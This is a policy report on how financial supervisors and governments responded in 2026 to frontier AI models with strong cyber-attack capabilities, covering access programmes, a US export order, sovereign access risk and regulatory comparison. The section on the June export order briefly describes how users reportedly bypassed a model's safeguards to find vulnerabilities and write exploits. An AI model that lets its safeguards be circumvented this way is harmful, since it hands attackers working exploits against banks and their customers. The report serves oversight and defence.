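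In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published two technology risk bulletins, one on generative and agentic AI and one on frontier AI. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the bulletins describe how advances in AI amplify existing risks and offer considerations for strengthening operational resilience. OSFI also expects boards and senior managers to receive timely, actionable information about how faster threats could affect the firm's ability to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from attacks.

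That last expectation is about the quality of reports to the board. For example, a report that 412 serious flaws are open doesn't give directors a decision to make. They can do more with a report that six of those flaws are on the server that handles online payments, that fixing them this week means closing the service for three hours, and that recovery from an attack would take two days.

OSFI's meetings with the industry on managing AI risk also led to a framework for adopting AI responsibly, which covers AI more broadly than the bulletin on frontier models. The framework and the bulletin are slightly in tension, because each new AI tool a bank adopts is another system to secure.

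The Prudential Authority of the South African Reserve Bank, which supervises banks and insurers, wrote to the financial sector on 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement and three weeks before the UK authorities' joint statement. It was one of the first supervisors to write specifically about frontier AI. Crisanto and colleagues report that the message set out expectations for managing cyber risk, including continuous monitoring and the role of boards and senior managers.

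Continuous monitoring matters more as attackers build exploits faster. A bank that scans its systems once a month will take about 15 days on average, and up to a month, to notice a flaw published between scans. That delay did little harm when attackers needed six weeks to build an exploit. If they need one day, the bank will usually be exposed before it knows about the flaw, however quickly it patches afterwards.

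South Africa's early start may also matter because developing countries have fewer resources and may be disproportionately exposed if attackers look for weaker defences, an IMF point that McCarthy Hockey repeated in her June speech. Continuous monitoring needs tools and trained staff, which the most exposed firms may struggle to afford.

The survey by Crisanto and colleagues does not cover what authorities in South Korea, India or mainland China have told their banks. Anthropic's June expansion of access included organisations in South Korea and India.

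## What do regulators want from AI developers and governments?

Supervisors can order a bank to fix its patching, but they can't tell Anthropic or OpenAI when to release a model or who may use it. The EU and the UK can place important technology suppliers under direct oversight, and CNA reported in December that EU regulators thought AI companies would probably come under financial supervision. Such supervision would cover the services developers sell to banks, but it would do little about criminals who attack a bank with a model it hasn't bought.

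Financial authorities have therefore had to ask others to act. They want defenders to get the strongest models early and governments to make sure developers release those models safely. Since June, they have also worried that a foreign government could cut off a bank's access to these models overnight.

### Which banks got the models

Project Glasswing began in April with eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in Mythos Preview usage credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were added on 2 June. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, or supply software that others rely on. Outsiders cannot tell how many are banks because Anthropic declined to name the new organisations,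 according to The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026).

Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by that measure favours makers of shared software and the largest banks over smaller banks. Smaller banks still benefit when shared software is repaired, but no partner will scan the payment software a bank wrote for itself, or notice that the bank left a server open to the internet.

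OpenAI admitted more financial firms from the start. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (16 April 2026) lists the first members of the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, including Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, US Bank and the asset manager BlackRock. Neither company's published list names a payment system or clearing house.

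By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or offered a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a vetted user, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable program to test it on, but would not attack a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, also attacked a live system.

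Both criminals and a bank's testers need this last step, which the testers use to learn whether the bank's defences would hold. OpenAI therefore checks these users more strictly and monitors what they do. Since 1 June it has also required them to protect their accounts against phishing.

Banks outside the US got access later. Anthropic said on 16 April that it would bring Mythos to UK financial institutions within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). On 12 May, OpenAI gave the Spanish bank BBVA, the German broker Scalable Capital and dozens of other European companies access to its latest models (Sandle, *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*, 2026). It also gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major UK banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide (FinTech Global, *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout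 to major UK banks*), and to Japan's three largest banks (FStech, *OpenAI gives Japanese banks access to most powerful cyber model*).

### Complaints from those left out

A European Commission spokesperson said in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, while Anthropic had been less forthcoming. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission said it would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI began in August 2026.

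Those powers come from the AI Act and would let officials examine a model, but they would not give an EU bank the right to use it. The ESRB still sees the Act as one possible way to address its concerns, because the Act applies to developers anywhere in the world once they place a model on the EU market or people in the EU use its output. The Act gives the EU less power over a developer that keeps its model out of Europe entirely.

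Lacking access to Mythos mattered less to European banks after OpenAI gave some of them access to its own technology, since GPT-5.5 had done about as well in AISI's tests. But the two models had different strengths in ExploitGym, so a bank with both would probably find flaws it would miss with only one. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Elderson said, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAI rides to the rescue*. He argued that being shut out made action by banks even more urgent.

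Small banks have a more lasting problem, because a developer that vets customers one by one will probably start with large ones. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with reduced restrictions in products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Previously, approved organisations had mostly used the company's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. The change may help small banks more than another expansion of the access list would, because a community bank that already pays a company to monitor its network could now benefit without applying to OpenAI. The ESRB suggests that banks could also extend their existing joint security initiatives to the new models.

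### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it was working towards a general release of models as capable as Mythos, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The releases are hard to reconcile with the earlier statement unless Anthropic finished the safeguards within that week or accepted weaker ones.

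On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the US. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and transfers of a model's underlying files. Restrictions based on nationality are awkward for banks, since even a New York bank employs foreign engineers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider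 whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

The government gave no details in its letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that somebody had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports of a more serious bypass that let users find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits.

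Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Anthropic had seen a demonstration, but it had a commercial reason to play the problem down. The method it described shows why safeguards are hard to design, because a bank's programmer and an intruder with a stolen copy of the bank's code could make identical requests.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and on 1 July foreign users regained access to Fable 5, with tighter safeguards, after 19 days without it. The order applied only to Anthropic, and on 22 June Axios reported that OpenAI had taken on eight partners, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU's institutions.

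### Sovereign access risk

Before June, a bank could treat the loss of an AI model as an ordinary supplier problem, like a bankruptcy or an outage, which contracts usually provide for. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the law requires a withdrawal, the supplier cannot fix it and the customer usually has no claim under the contract. APRA calls this danger sovereign access risk.

Suppose a bank loses access to an AI model halfway through scanning 400 applications. Its security team is left with a list of possible flaws that the model hasn't finished checking, and patches it can no longer ask the model to explain. If the team has already tried the same work on another model, it loses a few days. If it built its tools around one model, it may lose weeks, and the flaws remain in the meantime.

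The choice of fallback matters too. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several, including guarantees negotiated between governments and capacity shared within a region.

| Fallback | What it protects against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second American developer | Failure of one company, or an order aimed at one company | The same government can restrict both |
| An open-weight model the bank has already downloaded | Withdrawal by any developer or government | Some months behind the best closed models, and the bank must run it |
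| A model built in the bank's own region | Restrictions by the US or China | Very expensive to keep close to the frontier |
| A government guarantee of access | Sudden withdrawal without consultation | Depends on the promise holding in a crisis |

Many banks would choose a second American developer first, because it is cheap and the models are good. That would have worked in June, but it would not work if Washington restricted a whole class of models. A regional alternative is the hardest to provide. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models is growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power. They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The US kept the ability to deny other countries GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US.

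The ESRB fears that access to AI models with cyber capabilities could become a source of "geopolitical leverage". It notes that Mistral, in France, is the only leading AI provider used by EU financial firms that has its headquarters in the EU. It finds it entirely conceivable that governments will come to control these models as they once controlled encryption. It also warns that banks outside the EU could gain a competitive advantage, and that European banks might pay more to borrow if investors came to see Europe as poorly defended.

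The ESRB did not quantify any of these costs. Its report, published on 7 July, still described access to Anthropic's latest models as limited to US nationals, although foreign users had regained access to Fable 5 six days earlier.

Woodward and Rogoyski are less alarmed about the immediate danger. They write that basic security failures still cause most successful intrusions, so dependence on foreign models is mainly a future risk that grows as the models improve.

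### The G7 and the Financial Stability Board

Financial authorities first took their requests to the G7, whose finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 and 19 May with the heads of the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, according to the G7 communiqué (2026). The ministers and governors agreed to share information and draw up concrete measures against attacks using the newest models, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026). Japan's finance minister, Katayama, named Mythos when she described the agreement to exchange more information, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

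Less than four weeks later, the US issued its export order, at first without an exemption for allies, and the other G7 countries lost access to the models along with everyone else. A promise to share information evidently did not oblige the US to exempt them, which suggests that allies that want assured access need a specific commitment to it.

The G7's leaders met five days after the order. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that they called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate. They also planned to have their finance ministers and central bank governors examine AI's opportunities and risks for the financial sector. Because these are commitments to talk and study, it is hard to tell when a government would be breaking them.

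The most direct request to governments came from Bailey, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, in a two-page letter dated 28 August, shortly before a meeting of the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in Asheville, North Carolina. He called frontier AI's possible effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern", as quoted in FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*. In the Financial Stability Board (2026) summary, the phrase follows an account of what frontier models can do, so it seems to rank cyber risk first among the dangers of frontier AI. Some headlines presented it as the greatest threat facing the financial system, but Bailey also warned at length about government debt, private credit and borrowing in equity markets.

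According to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026), he told the ministers that the risks "will not respect national borders" and that many countries lack "protocols" for overseeing how companies build, release and deploy advanced models. He asked governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority. Finance ministers do not usually regulate AI, but they sit in cabinet with the ministers who do, and a warning about banks may carry weight there.

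PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets the letter as a call for developers to test and secure their models before banks have to cope with them. That is a fair reading of the letter's direction, although the published passages contain no specific test, threshold or penalty. The FSB cannot impose any of these because it coordinates national authorities and does not regulate AI companies. It said it was considering what it could do within its mandate.

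A commitment was hard to win at the meeting because ministers also had a war, high inflation and rising borrowing costs to discuss, and the host government had chosen voluntary cooperation with developers in its June executive order.

### What would testing before release achieve?

A useful protocol would have to settle who tests a model, what result counts as a failure, and who can then stop the release. The restriction of Fable 5 shows why an agreed definition of failure matters. Anthropic says it spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private testers before launch. Three days after launch, the US government restricted the model because of a bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases, because nobody can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

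In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they use a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts. This goes further than Bailey's published request. Anthropic's objection was to an order that arrived on a Friday evening without published criteria.

The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights. Neither institute had the authority to stop the Chinese company from releasing them. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterwards, but a testing protocol would protect banks only if every country where developers work applied it.

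Some dangers arise before a model is released. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in OpenAI's own tests. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how developers deploy and contain their models. Bailey's letter covers development as well as release, so a government that followed it fully would also have to examine security inside the laboratories.

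### Should access be wide or narrow?

Supporters of narrow access want to delay attackers while defenders repair the most important software, which helps only if defenders can use the time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and AISI estimates a shorter lag for open-weight models.

If defenders have a six-month lead and find a flaw on the first day, the software's maker might take the full 90 days to issue a patch. In Verizon's data, the median full fix takes another 43 days, so half of the repairs would still be unfinished 133 days into the lead. On the same timeline, if defenders found a flaw more than about seven weeks into the lead, most organisations would not have repaired it by the time attackers caught up. Makers often patch sooner, but many organisations never complete the repair.

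One argument for wider access is the number of defenders. Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners are at most about one in a thousand of those. OpenAI says cyber capabilities should be broadly available to defenders, with more access for those who have earned more trust. The companies therefore agree that access should eventually be broad and differ mainly on how fast to expand it.

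Each additional user adds an account that a criminal could steal. As a made-up example, if each organisation had a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 18% with 200 organisations and almost 100% with 10,000. This growing risk explains why OpenAI insists on stronger logins as it admits more firms. A developer that notices a theft can close the account, which it cannot do with a leaked copy of the model.

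Wider access to strong models helps less if a bank cannot repair the flaws it already knows about. Anthropic says checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the slow part of the work, and it plans to shift its support there. A small bank with three engineers may gain more from a well-tested patch than from a model that reports 200 new problems. But nobody else will patch software the bank wrote itself, so the bank needs a strong model to examine that software, through its own account or a supplier's, before attackers have such a model.

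## Where do the authorities agree and differ?

Crisanto and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that financial authorities were converging on a "pragmatic response" to frontier AI, in which they reinforce existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience, write no special rules for AI, and ask firms to do the same work faster. This describes most of what authorities published in 2026, but authorities differ considerably in how hard they press firms, how much they do in public, and how much they worry about relying on foreign AI models.

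### How the Institute reached its finding

Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, compared official letters, speeches and reports from Australia, Canada, the EU, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, the UK and the US. Germany and Spain share the EU's rules, so the eleven jurisdictions have nine separate rulebooks.

The paper by Crisanto and colleagues follows the stages of cyber defence, from governance through protection and detection to response and recovery, and adds topics such as suppliers and information-sharing. It gives a few authorities as examples of each theme, including the ECB and Canada's OSFI for governance, Australia's ASIC for faster patching, and the ECB and Hong Kong's HKMA for recovery. It does not count how many authorities took each position, so the examples show that a theme recurs but not how widely.

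The sample is also biased towards agreement, because it consists of "selected" authorities that had responded to Mythos and excludes any that saw no need to respond. The paper is therefore good evidence that these authorities said similar things, but weaker evidence about supervisors worldwide.

Most authorities began with the same international standards, including 2016 guidance for shared infrastructures and the Basel Committee's 2021 principles, so "converging" overstates how far apart they started. They also read each other's work. Buch attached a reading list to her letter to euro-area banks that includes government guidance from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UK. A&O Shearman describes the ECB's letter as part of a "wave of coordinated regulatory responses". If authorities borrow from each other, their agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right than nine independent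 conclusions would be. The agreement is still useful to an international bank, which can run one security programme for all its supervisors.

### Does the finding hold?

The paper's abstract states that authorities are not introducing new AI-specific cyber regimes, and nothing published by early December contradicts that. The paper later states that the responses it reviewed do not introduce "new requirements for financial institutions". Singapore's compulsory AI-assisted testing, in force since 1 July, contradicts this broader claim.

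The paper's list of responses also hides some differences. It describes the ECB's letter as a request for proactive measures but leaves out the 31 October deadline. It also does not separate texts that supervisors can follow up on from texts that only provide information.

The EU's three supervisory authorities (ESAs) issued a joint statement on 31 July that covers firms in every part of finance. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) includes an annex of suggested actions that "does not establish additional requirements", and leaves firms to act in proportion to their size and risk.

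The finding concerns attacks on firms, whereas authorities are writing AI-specific texts about firms' own use of AI. Singapore published guidelines in October, and according to Goodwin the three main US bank regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks should manage the risks of their AI models. Crisanto and colleagues themselves want "targeted additions" for AI systems that act autonomously, such as activity logs, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. A bank that uses an AI agent to repair its software and keep up with attackers will therefore face more AI-specific expectations than one that patches by hand.

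### Eight jurisdictions compared

A dash in the table means that the main official texts, or published summaries of them, take no clear position. The entries for Japan and Canada rely mainly on short summaries by Crisanto and colleagues, so a dash there is only weak evidence that the authorities had no view.

| Jurisdiction | Main instruments and legal force | Audience | Deadline for firms | Who gains first? | AI defences | Foreign AI providers |
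|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Joint statement; applies existing rules, no new expectations | All regulated firms and market infrastructures | None | Depends on how fast models improve and firms repair | Firms should consider them | Concern about relying on a few developers, wherever they are |
| EU | ECB letter, a supervisory expectation under DORA; ESRB warning, with no duty to respond | About 110 large banks; mainly public authorities | Action plans by 31 October | Attackers, in the short to medium term | Useful with safeguards and human oversight | A main worry for the ESRB |
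| US | Federal speech, testimony and meetings; voluntary executive order; New York letters, advice under a binding state rule | Banks, the largest of them in person; New York licence holders | None | – | Encouraged; the order helps smaller operators get tools | None stated; the government restricted foreigners' access |
| Australia | Two letters; apply existing binding standards | Banks, insurers, pension funds and investment firms | None | – | Strongly encouraged, including patching by machine | A main worry: "sovereign access risk" |
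| Singapore | Advisory, then a testing requirement of unstated legal form | Key financial firms | Testing since 1 July; no date for action plans | – | Required for some tests | – |
| Hong Kong | Circulars; supervisory expectations | All banks; brokers and other licensed firms | None | – | – | Concern about unequal information between jurisdictions |
| Japan | Formal request for short-term measures | Financial institutions | None reported | – | – | – |
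| Canada | Two technology risk bulletins; considerations for firms | Firms that OSFI supervises | None reported | – | Encourages responsible adoption of AI | – |

The column on whether attackers or defenders gain first has the fewest entries. The ESRB gives a definite answer, while the Bank of England says the outcome depends on things that firms and developers can still influence. Most of the other authorities ask for faster repairs without predicting who will win, which makes sense because their advice would be the same either way.

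The authorities that discuss AI defences all favour them, though Buch suggests using AI tools to find flaws only after a thorough assessment of their benefits and risks. The ESAs want firms to investigate automated patching first for high-risk systems, then work towards extending it to backup and disaster recovery systems, with a way to undo each change. A faulty patch installed everywhere at once would break a bank's backups along with its main systems, but leaving backups unpatched gives attackers a way in.

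### Deadlines or general advice

Only the ECB and Singapore's central bank appear to have set firms a deadline. The ECB's applied to lenders such as Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

The EU, UK and Australian authorities all cite existing rules, which are the best-documented explanation for the lack of new regimes. This does not explain why only some authorities set deadlines, because all of these supervisors could have attached deadlines to their existing rules.

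The number of firms is a more likely reason, although no authority has publicly given it. The ECB has a supervisory team for each of its 110 or so banks, so somebody will read each plan. The UK's statement went to every regulated firm, and in the US the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency alone oversees 961 banks. Collecting a plan from every firm would achieve little if nobody had time to check them. Singapore also limited its requirement to key firms, which fits this explanation.

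Timing may also have affected how firm the demands were. The UK and Australian authorities wrote within six weeks of the Mythos announcement, while the ECB spent three months gathering information first. Singapore gave advice in April and made demands in July. But the FCA added no expectations in September, so more time does not always lead to firmer demands.

ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports that the US Fed's vice chair for supervision said rapid change in AI reinforces the need for "adaptable supervisory guidance and expectations". That is a reason to avoid fixed rules, though a supervisor could ask for a plan by a certain date without fixing its contents.

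The gap between the US and Europe is narrower for the biggest banks. Pape notes in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, so those subsidiaries had the same deadline. If such a group runs its technology centrally, a plan written for the ECB will probably cover systems that its New York business also uses. A small American bank with no European subsidiary has neither a deadline nor this indirect pressure.

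### Public letters or private meetings

Officials in the US, the UK, Singapore and Japan all met bankers privately. Afterwards, US federal supervisors mostly relied on speeches and testimony, while the other jurisdictions in the table published texts telling firms what to do about AI-enabled attacks.

The US made some of its discussions public. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) describes the 27 April roundtable of senior people from banks, asset managers, insurers, market infrastructures, technology firms and regulators. According to Auto Remarketing's *Fed's Bowman outlines 3 steps*, Bowman asked there whether bankers were comfortable discussing new technologies with their supervisors, and whether supervisors had set reasonable and effective expectations. Her questions are evidence that she values conversation and is wary of discouraging banks, but they do not establish that this is why the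 Fed sent no letter.

Several federal agencies supervise American banks, but their need to agree on a text doesn't seem to explain the lack of a joint warning. The Fed and two other regulators published joint guidance on banks' models only ten days after the Mythos announcement, so they can evidently agree on a document when they want one.

Access may also explain the difference in format. JPMorgan was a launch partner and Anthropic had reportedly briefed senior US officials, so those officials could call in the bankers on the day of the announcement. Supervisors elsewhere had to gather information first, and a letter is a natural way to pass on what they learned. The difference in access is documented, but its effect on the choice of format is an inference.

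Published advice can also reach people who did not attend the meetings. A software supplier can read the UK's joint statement, and Buch could include it in her reading list for euro-area banks.

### Dependence on foreign models

The EU and Australia both treat dependence on foreign AI as a serious problem, but the EU's ESRB asks governments to deal with it, while Australia's APRA asks firms' boards. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the text of its formal warning, calls for measures that would give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It adds that if developers give access only to certain kinds of institution or certain countries, they will fragment the EU's single market in finance. The ESRB also wants the EU to build up its own expertise and "strategic autonomy". APRA wants each firm's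 board to know what it would use if a model disappeared.

Buch's letter came out on the same day as the ESRB's warning and does not mention foreign AI developers. She may have left them out because a bank cannot negotiate access with the US government. A bank could still test a substitute in advance, as APRA advises, so the letter omits a step that banks can take themselves.

The ESRB gives the developers' location as its reason. Location probably explains the US position too, but that is an inference from two facts: American banks buy from American companies, and their own government restricted access in June.

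Japan and Singapore also rely on American models, but their authorities have said little about it, so location does not explain the remaining differences in the table. Timing explains some of this silence, because the UK's joint statement, Japan's formal request and Hong Kong's circulars all came before the US export order of 12 June. Access may explain more, since developers had promised or given strong models to large UK and Japanese banks, while EU officials complained of being left out.

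Singapore is an exception, because its government had no access to Mythos in May but played down the problem. It considered GPT-5.5 a comparable substitute, so it had less reason to worry about access to any one model. Some Australian organisations gained access to Mythos in June and lost it days later, which may have worried APRA more than never having had it.

The ESAs have asked the technology suppliers they oversee how they are adapting to the new models, and expect to cover the threat in their 2027 examinations. These checks may reveal weaknesses at a cloud provider, but they will not give a bank access to a model that another government has blocked.

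### Do warnings without new rules achieve anything?

Critics of the warnings can quote the authorities' own disclaimers, and most of the advice repeats what banks should already have been doing. Participants in Australia's roundtables said Anthropic's announcement got their boards' attention, so regulators' letters may have added little to the alarm. Verizon's data shows a lack of progress on first-week patching. This predates the 2026 warnings, but it gives little reason to think that urging alone speeds up repairs.

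The usual objection to rules on frontier AI is that they would be out of date by the time they took effect. EU legislators adopted DORA in December 2022, and it began to apply 25 months later. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held for 25 months, the length would grow about fortyfold. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require makers of software and hardware to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, dates from October 2024 and will not apply fully until December 2027.

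These delays are a strong argument against rules that describe particular models or set a fixed number of days for every patch, but a weaker argument against rules in general. DORA has no provisions specific to frontier AI, yet its requirements on testing, recovery and suppliers remain useful. Singapore introduced its testing requirement quickly, and the requirement should also stay useful because testers who must use advanced models can switch to stronger ones as they appear.

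Waiting for the technology to settle also has drawbacks. In April, US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their new guidance on banks' models because the technology was "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the problems themselves. The guidance covers banks' own models, not cyber attacks, but the same objection applies to both. Although fast change makes detailed rules hard to write, it also means that firms, especially small ones, need more help.

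Baker McKenzie interprets the UK's joint statement as creating no new rules but showing how supervisors will read the existing ones. Such a text can be useful, but it is more useful if supervisors can check what a firm did in response, as the ECB can with its banks' action plans.
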